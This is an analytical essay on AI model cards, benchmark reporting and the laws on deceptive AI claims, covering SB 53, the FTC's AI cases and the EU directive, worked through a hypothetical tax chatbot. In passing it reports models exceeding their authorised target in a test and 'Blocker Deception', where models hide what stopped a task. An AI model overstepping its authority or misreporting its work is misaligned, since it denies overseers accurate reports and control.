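Documentation is thinner for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Seven experts looked for public information on 45 points about each agent, and at least one other person checked every entry. The researchers did not test the agents.

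Eight of the 45 points concerned safety and evaluation. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on these points (56%). Products for businesses had the most gaps, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Only nine agents came with scores on capability benchmarks, and 25 had no published results from the company's own safety tests. A company may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures are weak evidence of how carefully it worked. The researchers asked all the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents.

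Nearly all of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four had a system card of their own. Firm A may publish a long card about its model, but Firm B adds instructions, tools and access to customers' data to build its chatbot, and many of the mistakes will come from how these work together. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, is a real example. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot had hired a security firm to attack the product but published neither the methods nor the results. They also point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and that its business customers cannot inspect the model.

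### How a true score can mislead

A company can mislead buyers with accurate benchmark scores, most easily by publishing only the favorable ones. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run the same ten benchmarks. By chance, each model will probably score higher on about five. If each company publishes only the results where its model came out ahead, both will appear to have the better model.

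Choosing among versions of a model can inflate scores in a similar way. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, studied LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Each version's score depends partly on luck, so the highest score will usually have benefited from good luck. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points (the standard deviation), the best score among 27 equally good versions would be about 20 points too high on average.

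The version of a model that earns a score may also differ from the one people can use. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score that put its Maverick model in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but many readers assumed they would get the model with the high score. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

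Settings can have a similar effect even when the model is the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that covers the vast majority of use, and runs capability assessments at maximum effort, to find the upper limit. Both choices make sense in a safety document, which is meant to show how dangerous a model could be. But a buyer who expects the maximum-effort results will be disappointed if her product runs at a lower setting.

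OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the September model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds two qualifications. The company worried that the model might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. The results shown there also come from a special access programme, not from the product's normal configuration. Firm A's engineers might read both pages, but someone who sees "100%" in a news report probably won't read either.

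On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, the same announcement gives a score of 99.9%. In November, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both figures are correct, and the more relevant one for Firm B is from the setup that is more like its own software.

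### Where cards have become law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any general restrictions. The biggest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer can comply by including this information in a system card or model card, under a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces.

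The law also bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It applies wherever the developer makes the statement, so a false claim in a card can break the law even if it never appears in an advertisement.

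But "catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the thresholds as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of the ways on a list, which, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, include a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight. Suppose Firm A's model gave two million people wrong tax advice that cost each of them $600. The total loss would be $1.2 billion, but wrong advice is not on the list. Firm A could therefore exaggerate the model's accuracy on tax questions without breaking this particular rule.

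Enforcement is another weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that California's attorney general would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. The organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but its description of the problem seems fair, since few outsiders could tell whether a company's account of its own risk assessment was accurate.

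Two other states have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to addressing the complaint about checking, because it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

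A federal rule for health software is more useful to people who rely on a product's output. It covers AI that predicts something about a patient, such as the risk of a serious infection, when a developer supplies it with certified medical records software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) says the rule, which dates from late 2023, requires developers to disclose 31 "source attributes", standard facts about how they built, validated and maintain the tool. A hospital could use them to check whether a developer had tested its tool on patients like the hospital's.

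ASTP/ONC, the responsible office in the US health department, proposed abolishing this requirement on 22 December 2025, according to its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview*. The plan would remove 34 of the 60 standards for certified health software and revise seven others. One revision would "fully remove" what ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls the AI "model card" requirements. The plan was still a proposal on 6 August 2026, when The Regulatory Review criticised it.

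According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a February letter about the plan, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison also helps the office's case, since many shoppers ignore nutrition labels and a busy doctor may never open the list of attributes. But a hospital's purchasing staff might read the list once before they buy a tool for thousands of patients, and a study of doctors alone would miss that benefit. The requirement had also applied for only about a year when the office proposed to remove it, which is little time to demonstrate clinical utility.

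The four sets of rules serve different readers:

| Rule | What companies must provide | Who can make most use of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Intended uses, and assessments of catastrophic risk | Regulators and researchers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Regulators and researchers |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Independent audits, from 2028 | Regulators |
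| Health-software rule (federal) | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Hospitals and clinicians |

None of them is mainly for consumers. For example, patients have no right to see the source attributes, nor do a bank's customers have a right to see the EU's Model Documentation Form.

### Cards as evidence of deception

Apart from SB 53's ban, little law deals specifically with false statements in cards. There seems to be no court decision on whether a model card can deceive consumers, so lawyers have to argue from general principles. Some of these are well settled in the United States, including the rule that an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim when making it, but how they apply to cards is open to argument. A card could be the misleading claim itself, the evidence behind a claim, or proof that the company knew its advertising was wrong.

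The case for treating a card as a claim is strongest when the company expects buyers to read it. Suppose Firm B chooses Firm A's model because of a false score in the model's card. Firm B has relied on a public statement about a product, as it might rely on a brochure. Firm A could answer that the card was a technical document for experts, who would understand its caveats, but that answer would be less convincing if Firm A had repeated the score on its sales page. The bank's customer would have a harder case to make, because she never saw the card, and it could hardly have influenced her unless someone told her what it said.

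Companies will also want to use cards to substantiate advertising claims, but whether a card supports a claim depends on the details of the tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. The test supports that statement, but would not support an advertisement claiming that the model never exceeds its authority. Even 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%, and a different task might produce a different rate. OpenAI added a similar warning about settings to the system card.

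Firm B could not rely on Firm A's card to support its own "98% accurate" claim. General test scores do not measure performance on tax questions, and the chatbot has instructions and tools that Firm A never tested. In most cases, Firm B could not repeat Firm A's tests, because few developers publish the code and prompts. Firm B would need results from testing its own chatbot on questions like those its customers ask.

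An advertiser that had relied on the HealthBench scores before they were corrected could argue that it had reasonable evidence at the time. That argument would get weaker after 22 September, when the card itself showed that the original scores were wrong. A careful advertiser would therefore record which version of a card it used and check for updates as long as the advertisement runs.

Cards may be most powerful as proof of what a company knew. Suppose Firm B reports 35% accuracy for self-employed people in its card but promises "reliable answers for every taxpayer" on its website. The FTC could use the card to show that the promise was false, and wouldn't need to prove that anyone at Firm B had noticed the conflict. A customer suing for fraud would generally have to prove that Firm B knew the promise was false or didn't care whether it was true. The card would help her prove this, and a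 dated change log could show when the firm found out.

Real cases will usually be less clear. The GPT-6.2 card has a section called "Blocker Deception", on models that fail to mention what stopped them from finishing a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". A customer whose unfinished task caused a loss might argue that the card contradicts the announcement. OpenAI could reply that the announcement also reported the problem, and that work can meet professional standards in general without being free of mistakes. A court would have to decide how an ordinary buyer would understand the phrase.

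A company might also argue in its defence that its card disclosed the flaw. This should rarely work if the people who saw the advertisement were unlikely to see the card. Raji and colleagues found that police users did not read the manuals containing Amazon's advice to police about Rekognition, and a sentence on page 80 of a system card is no easier to find.

All this gives companies a reason to write less. If Firm B never tests its chatbot on self-employed people's questions, its card will contain no embarrassing results for a customer's lawyer to quote. A firm that tested thoroughly and published the results could end up worse off than one that avoided testing. The duty to hold evidence reduces this advantage, because a firm that never tested its product cannot support a claim about how well it works. But that duty applies only to firms that make such a claim, so one that merely advertises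 "help with your taxes" could still be better off not knowing. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects honest companies from liability for some of their mistakes, but it does not stop anyone from using an accurate admission against them. Authorities could go further and reduce the penalty for a company that had prominently published a flaw, but not for one that had never looked for it.

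## When US law treats a claim about an AI product as deceptive

The US rule that advertisers need evidence for their factual claims comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by almost any business.

The Act does not define deception. The FTC (1983) explained how it understands the word in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee that drew on decades of earlier cases. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC still relies on the statement. Under it, a company deceives people if three things are true:

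- The company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances could be misled by it.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

Because a claim only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was actually fooled. It also doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, as ACC, an association of company lawyers, notes in a guide to advertising law.

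The test also doesn't require intent to deceive. A founder who sincerely believes her chatbot is 98% accurate can still break the law if she is wrong, because her mistake misleads customers as much as a lie would. But evidence of intent can help the FTC. If a company meant to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that buyers could reasonably take that meaning from the advertisement and that it mattered to them. An internal email saying "let them think we tested it on real tax returns" would therefore be very useful evidence.

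The FTC considers how reasonable consumers would understand a claim, so a claim isn't deceptive just because a few people misread it unreasonably. The FTC's example is Danish pastry, which a US bakery can sell under that name even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if most reasonable consumers understand it correctly, as long as it misleads a "significant minority" of them. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A company advertising to doctors can assume medical knowledge, but one advertising a tax chatbot to recent immigrants can't assume that they know the US tax system.

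The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since companies rarely pay to advertise things that buyers don't care about. It usually presumes the same of information about a product's safety, cost or effectiveness. For other information, it may need evidence that buyers care, such as a survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. Buyers' preferences don't have to be sensible. If people prefer a chatbot trained on official tax guidance, a false claim that a chatbot had this training is material even if the training would make no difference to its answers.

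### Express claims, implied claims and puffery

An express claim's meaning is clear from its words. For an implied claim, the FTC has to work out what buyers would infer, and it can often do so from the advertisement alone. For example, Listerine's label described the mouthwash as killing germs "by millions on contact", right before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the label implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

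Sometimes the advertisement alone doesn't show what consumers took it to mean, and the FTC needs a survey, expert opinion or consumer testimony. The FTC once accused a company of leading tourists in Alaska to believe that its unmarked souvenirs were handmade by Alaska Natives, but dismissed the complaint because its lawyers had no evidence that tourists believed this. A chatbot whose icon is an owl in a graduation cap might raise the same difficulty. The owl may suggest expertise, but the FTC would need evidence that users took it that way.

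How far the FTC can go in finding implied claims is now also a political question. A July 2026 FTC proposal would treat AI companies as implicitly promising that their output is free of ideological bias, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't take it seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. "The friendliest way to do your taxes" is puffery. But exaggerated words can lose this protection when they appear beside factual claims. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC replied that the phrase made buyers more likely to believe the company's claims that its antenna was better than competing ones.

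Much AI advertising falls between puffery and numerical claims such as "98%", which are about as far from puffery as claims can get. "Works like an expert" includes no number, but a buyer could reasonably take it to mean that the product's answers are about as good as an expert's, and someone could test that.

The FTC also says it will examine a case closely before suing over products that are cheap, often bought and easy to judge. Someone who dislikes a brand of crisps won't buy it twice, so the seller has little to gain from lying about the taste. Many AI products are cheap and used every day, but users often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Customers could keep using a chatbot that gives wrong tax answers until the tax authority contacts them.

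### Evidence before the advertisement

A factual claim usually implies that the company has some basis for it. Under the 1983 statement, advertising a claim without a reasonable basis is therefore deceptive, even if the claim turns out to be true. If Firm B had guessed 98%, advertised it for a year and then measured 98%, it would still have broken the law during that year.

How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. An advertisement that refers to a particular kind of support, such as "clinical trials show", requires that kind of support. Otherwise the FTC weighs several factors, which it listed in a 1984 statement:

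- the type of claim and product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable

An app that suggests films needs less testing than one that suggests doses of medicine. How these factors apply to AI is not settled. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

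Ambiguity in an advertising claim counts against the advertiser. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explained this in a case about IntelliVision, which advertised its face-recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". People disagree about what bias means. It could mean different error rates for different groups or discriminatory intentions. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, declined to choose a definition. He reasoned that because IntelliVision hadn't defined the word, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation was that error rates were equal across groups, and the software's weren't.

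The same reasoning applies to many claims besides those about bias. "Accurate", "reliable", "safe" and "expert-level" each have several reasonable meanings, and an AI company that uses one of these terms without defining it must be able to support all of its reasonable meanings. Defining the term in the advertisement is much easier.

### The FTC's cases

The FTC has applied these principles to AI products in several cases. The five in this table all ended in settlements, so the facts given are the FTC's allegations rather than court findings.

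| Company | Claim | Evidence the company had | Main remedy | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Scanners find all weapons and ignore harmless items | A report that it had helped to shape | Some schools could cancel their contracts | December 2024 |
| IntelliVision | Face recognition with top accuracy and "zero" bias | No supporting tests, and official results that contradicted it | Future claims need reliable testing | January 2025 |
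| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" that works like a human one | No comparison with a lawyer | $193,000, and notice to subscribers | January 2025 |
| Workado | 98% accuracy in detecting AI text | Somebody else's tests on academic writing | Future claims need reliable evidence | August 2025 |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | AI that finds buyers by listening to conversations | None, because the product didn't do this | $930,000 in total | August 2026 |

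Cox's case is the simplest. Cox and two smaller marketing firms sold local businesses a service called "Active Listening". They said it used AI to pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, then showed advertisements to people who had talked about buying something. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that customers instead got email lists that the firms had bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The FTC (2026) announced the settlements in May and made them final on 26 August. Cox is paying $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each (*Cox Media Group is paying $880,000 to settle FTC charges*, 2026).

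The firms also claimed that people had agreed to the listening, which the FTC alleged was false. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the FTC's position was that the service would have been illegal even if it had worked as advertised.

For $36 every two months, DoNotPay subscribers could use a chatbot to write demand letters, contracts and papers for small claims court. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, describes what happened when someone who had been assaulted chose the "Sue Now" feature. The chatbot asked for a "short phrase" about the incident and produced a half-page letter. None of the technology behind it had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of US law. DoNotPay had not hired any lawyers to check the documents, and its staff had not tested most of the legal features.

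Its website also quoted praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website for young people. The company promised that another feature would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the feature could not do so.

The FTC quoted DoNotPay's phrase "robot lawyer" alongside concrete promises, such as "ironclad" letters tailored to the customer's case, and treated them together as a claim that the service operated like a human lawyer. On its own, the phrase could have been a joke or puffery. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order bars the company from advertising that any online product,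 legal or otherwise, performs a professional service like a human unless it has evidence.

Workado's case is closest to the tax chatbot's because the 98% figure was real. It came from students in Norway who had trained a model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. Workado built its detector on that model and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, half of the model's training text was research abstracts written by humans and half was abstracts written by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. The company told them that the detector had been trained on text that included blog posts and Wikipedia, and that it worked on text from other models, such as Claude.

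The students had published results for other kinds of writing too, so anyone at Workado could have looked them up. On non-academic text, the model was right at best 74.5% of the time overall and caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The second figure covers only AI text, though people often quote it as the detector's overall accuracy. If both figures come from a test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model must have classified about 96% of the human text correctly. A a student who fears a false accusation would then have less cause for alarm, but the model would still be a poor product for a publisher who wants to catch AI articles, because it would miss nearly half of them.

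Workado did no tests of its own. The proposed order would require the company to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within one day of making any claim about how well a detector works (FTC, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order*, 2025). This small disclosure duty would bind only Workado, but the AI Act has no duty of this kind for most chatbots.

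IntelliVision told business customers that its face-recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. It had submitted the software for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that compares such programs. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the software was not in NIST's top 100 in December 2023 for one common error, failing to recognise a person it should know. NIST also found that its error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth.

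The company had said that it trained the software on "millions of faces", but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those pictures. Even if the copies brought the number of images into the millions, they showed the same people. The buyers were mostly manufacturers that put the software into products such as home security systems, so Section 5 protects companies like the bank as well as individuals.

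Evolv sold walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The FTC alleged that the school then raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half of all students without weapons set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 every morning and would save little on staff.

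Evolv needed evidence that its scanners found weapons and did not sound for laptops at the same setting. Either half of the claim would have been easy to support alone, since a scanner could find every weapon by sounding for everyone, or avoid sounding for laptops by never sounding at all. Similarly, a chatbot that declines hard questions could be right in 98% of the answers it gives and still be no help to most of the people who ask.

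Evolv had promoted a report on its scanners as coming from a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), issued in that case, summarised the complaint as alleging that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove negative results, and sponsored lunches at their conferences. Claims about a test can therefore be deceptive even when claims about the product are not. This is relevant to AI companies that pay for evaluations or choose what evaluators may publish, many of which call their evaluators independent.

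Inside Global Tech quotes the complaint's argument that calling Evolv's product "weapons detection" instead of a metal detector "is solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal. The court order covers future claims that Evolv makes through product names.

The FTC has pursued these cases under both parties. It brought the DoNotPay and IntelliVision cases under Lina Khan, a Democrat, and the Workado and Cox cases under Republican leadership. The votes were unanimous, apart from one commissioner's objection to part of the Evolv remedy. The FTC has been less consistent about companies whose tools may help others deceive people, such as the writing service Rytr, but those cases rest on a different theory of liability.

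### States and industry self-regulation

States also bring AI cases under their own laws against deceptive practices. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given Pieces their patients' data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Attorney General alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if it advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor check it. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses.

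A rate this low is very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined. Counting only errors that could kill a patient would give a much lower rate than also counting a wrong allergy. Hospitals can't judge the number without knowing the definition, which the settlement addresses.

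California's case against Tesla is more useful as a precedent than the settlements, because Tesla fought it. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since both products need a driver who is watching the road. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found that the names and related marketing were misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

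The DMV accepted the finding in December 2025, but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its self-driving product. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not lose its licence. Tesla went to court that month to challenge the finding.

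A product name has more effect than an ordinary slogan because it appears in every advertisement, review and conversation about the product, usually without any explanation beside it. The remedy came more than three years after the accusation, and many people bought the cars in that time.

The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. The Division reviews advertisements and asks companies to change those that lack support. It can't fine anyone, but it can refer a company that ignores its recommendations to the FTC. In June 2025, it published a decision about Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft had advertised that between 67% and 75% of users said they were more productive, depending on how long they had used Copilot. The Division found that the study behind the claim measured how productive people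 felt, which was not good evidence that they got more done. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

This decision is strict, since the claim did include the words "users say", but it is sensible. Someone who lets an AI write a report may feel that the work went quickly and forget that a colleague later spent an hour correcting it, and a company buying thousands of licences wants to know about that extra time.

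### The tax chatbot's "98% accurate"

Firm B measured its chatbot's accuracy at 98% on simple test questions, but the chatbot answers 80% of customers' questions correctly. Whether the firm's advertisement is deceptive depends on each part of the legal test.

**What the claim means.** "98% accurate" is an express claim with at least two reasonable readings. A customer may think that 98% of answers to people like her are correct, while an engineer may think that the chatbot scored 98% on some test. Although the engineer's reading is true, Firm B is liable if a significant minority of reasonable customers would take the customer's reading, and most probably would. The FTC could very likely infer this from the advertisement without a survey, since the obvious use of a tax chatbot is to answer one's own tax questions.

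Whether Firm B's claim is deceptive could depend on its audience. If the firm made the claim only in a sales presentation to banks, the FTC would consider how a reasonable purchasing manager would understand it. A manager at a large bank might know that scores depend on the test and ask what the questions were. But IntelliVision also sold to businesses, and the FTC did not excuse it on the ground that those businesses could have looked up NIST's results. If the bank repeats the figure to its customers, their understanding matters too.

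The FTC would presume that the claim matters because it is express and about how well the product works. Firm B could try to rebut this with evidence that customers would have used the chatbot just as much at 80%, but it would have to explain why it put the number in the advertisement.

**What evidence Firm B had.** The FTC could argue that the claim is false, but it would then need some evidence of the chatbot's real accuracy. It could also argue, as it did against Workado, that Firm B made the claim without support. For that argument, the FTC would not need the 80% figure and would only have to show that Firm B's questions were much easier than its customers'.

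The factors from the 1984 statement favour a fairly high standard here, because wrong tax advice can be costly and having a tax adviser mark some real answers is cheap. If the adviser marked 300 answers and 80% were correct, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way, which easily rules out 98%.

So the claim is very probably deceptive. Cases are harder when the gap between claimed and actual accuracy is small. If the chatbot were right 96% of the time instead of the claimed 98%, the FTC could still call the figure inaccurate, but Firm B might show that few customers would have acted differently had they known. Even so, the chatbot would give twice as many wrong answers as the claim implied.

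### Unfairness and companies that say nothing

Suppose Firm B dropped the number and advertised only "help with your taxes". The deception test would still apply to some extent. Selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, so hiding that it isn't can be a misleading omission. In the imaginary model card, the chatbot answered only 35% of self-employed people's questions correctly, so offering it to them without a warning looks deceptive. The case would be much weaker for employees, whose questions it answered correctly 85% of the time, because nobody has decided how accurate a chatbot has to be to count as help.

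The FTC does not require companies to disclose every useful fact, and a company that makes few claims about its product has little to correct. The FTC once rejected a proposal to require nutrition information in food advertisements generally, reasoning that the need for disclosure depends on what an advertisement claims.

Unfairness is a separate violation, and a practice can be unfair without a misleading claim. The FTC must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act.

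The FTC and Firm B would dispute each part. The FTC would have to add up customers' penalties and overpaid tax. Firm B would argue that customers could have checked with an adviser, and the FTC would reply that they used the chatbot because they couldn't judge the answers or afford an adviser. Someone would then have to compare the losses from the wrong answers with the value of quick, cheap and correct answers to the other four-fifths of questions. If most of those customers would otherwise have guessed, the chatbot may leave them better off.

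The FTC doesn't have to do any of this accounting to prove deception, which is the main reason capability cases usually rest on it. The agency already has the advertisement and only needs to show that the product, or the evidence for it, falls short of what the advertisement claims. Both counts against Evolv alleged deception, even though the case involved a stabbing.

The FTC has relied on unfairness before to impose a general duty to disclose. Home insulation used to come with no standard measure of how well it kept heat in, so buyers could not compare products or avoid bad ones. The FTC required sellers to test insulation by a set method and disclose the result in their advertising. It justified the general duty as a remedy for unfairness because even buyers who had not been misled could not avoid the harm.

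People who buy AI advice are in much the same position. But a chatbot's accuracy changes with the questions it is asked, whereas insulation resists heat about equally well in every house. An equivalent rule would need a standard set of questions for each kind of advice, and someone would have to keep replacing the questions so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers.

### What happens to a company that deceives

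The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so the consequences are often mild at first. But a company that later breaks an FTC order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Cox and its partners will be under their orders for 20 years.

Getting money back for customers is also difficult. For years, the FTC obtained refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows courts to order injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section doesn't allow courts to order refunds. The FTC can still seek them by a slower route, or accept them in a settlement, as it did with DoNotPay.

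The Evolv settlement shows how little room the FTC has to provide relief to customers under Section 13(b). The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) let certain schools cancel contracts from April 2022 to June 2023 and stop paying. It did not refund past payments, and it excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners or had tried the product in a pilot. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that Section 13(b) does not allow even this remedy. Ferguson voted for it because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments, but he placed it "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

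The bank's customer can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC enforces it. She would have to rely on her state's consumer law, and many states let individuals sue under theirs.

The FTC's next actions may involve much larger companies. An FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers was confirmed on 30 September 2026. An investigation comes before any allegation. FTC staff can demand documents and testimony, then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or ask the commissioners to approve a complaint. The confirmation does not establish that the investigation is about capability claims, or that any of the companies broke the law. If it does cover such claims, staff would have good reason to request the companies' unpublished test results, which would show what evidence each company had when it advertised.

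## When EU consumer law treats silence about limitations as unfair

In the United States, a company that says little about its product has some protection because the FTC usually needs a claim to test. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) deals with silence more directly by banning misleading omissions as well as misleading claims. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has used the Italian version of that ban to investigate three chatbot companies over what they told users about hallucinations.

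A directive is an EU law that each member country writes into its own law, so national authorities and courts enforce it. This directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. If Firm B mentions its 98% figure only in a sales meeting with the bank, the directive doesn't apply, though other rules on advertising between businesses may. The directive applies once the figure reaches the bank's customers. It covers whatever a company does, says or leaves out in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product, before and after the sale, including the text around a chat window.

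### How the directive works

Article 5 contains the general ban, which applies when two conditions are met. The first is that the company falls short of "professional diligence", the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest business in its field. The second is that the practice is likely to impair consumers' judgement enough that they make a decision about the product they would not otherwise have made. Firm B would probably fall short of professional diligence if it put a tax chatbot online without testing it on any real questions.

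Misleading practices are unfair in their own right, so an authority can usually apply Article 6 or 7 directly. Article 6 covers misleading actions, which include false statements and true ones whose presentation deceives people about certain features of the product, such as its risks, the results to expect from it, or the "results and material features of tests". Firm B's advertisement closely fits this description because it left out that the test questions were easy.

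Article 7 covers misleading omissions. A company breaks it by leaving out information that the average consumer needs in the circumstances, if the omission is likely to change a decision about the product. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. Firm B could break Article 7 by advertising "help with your taxes" without mentioning that its chatbot is 35% accurate for self-employed people, who would very probably go elsewhere if they knew. Authorities must allow for a lack of space, which might excuse a ten-second radio advertisement, but a chat window has room for a sentence about accuracy.

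Article 7 does not require companies to publish everything they know. When an advertisement gives a product's features and price, a short list of facts automatically counts as material, including the product's "main characteristics". The list doesn't mention error rates, so an authority would have to argue that accuracy is a main characteristic of a product people use for its answers. That argument seems fairly easy to make about tax advice.

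Under Article 12, an authority or court can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. Unlike the US rule on substantiation, Article 12 doesn't require the company to have had the evidence when it advertised. Firm B could therefore satisfy Article 12 even if it had guessed the 98% figure and confirmed it on customers' own questions only after the authority wrote to it. The authority might still argue that guessing showed a lack of professional diligence, but it would struggle to show that a correct figure had led anyone to a worse decision.

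Article 12 is also less useful against silence, because a company that says nothing has made no claim to prove. To show that Firm B left out the 35% figure, the authority would first have to learn that the chatbot did badly on self-employed people's questions. The authority would not have to prove that anyone lost money, or that Firm B was careless or meant to mislead.

### The average consumer

Both kinds of misleading practice depend on how an "average consumer" would react, meaning someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Judges and officials can decide without a survey how this imaginary person would behave. If a company aims its advertising at one group, such as students filing their first tax return, judges and officials consider the average member of that group. The directive also protects people whose age, illness or credulity makes them especially vulnerable,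 if the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them.

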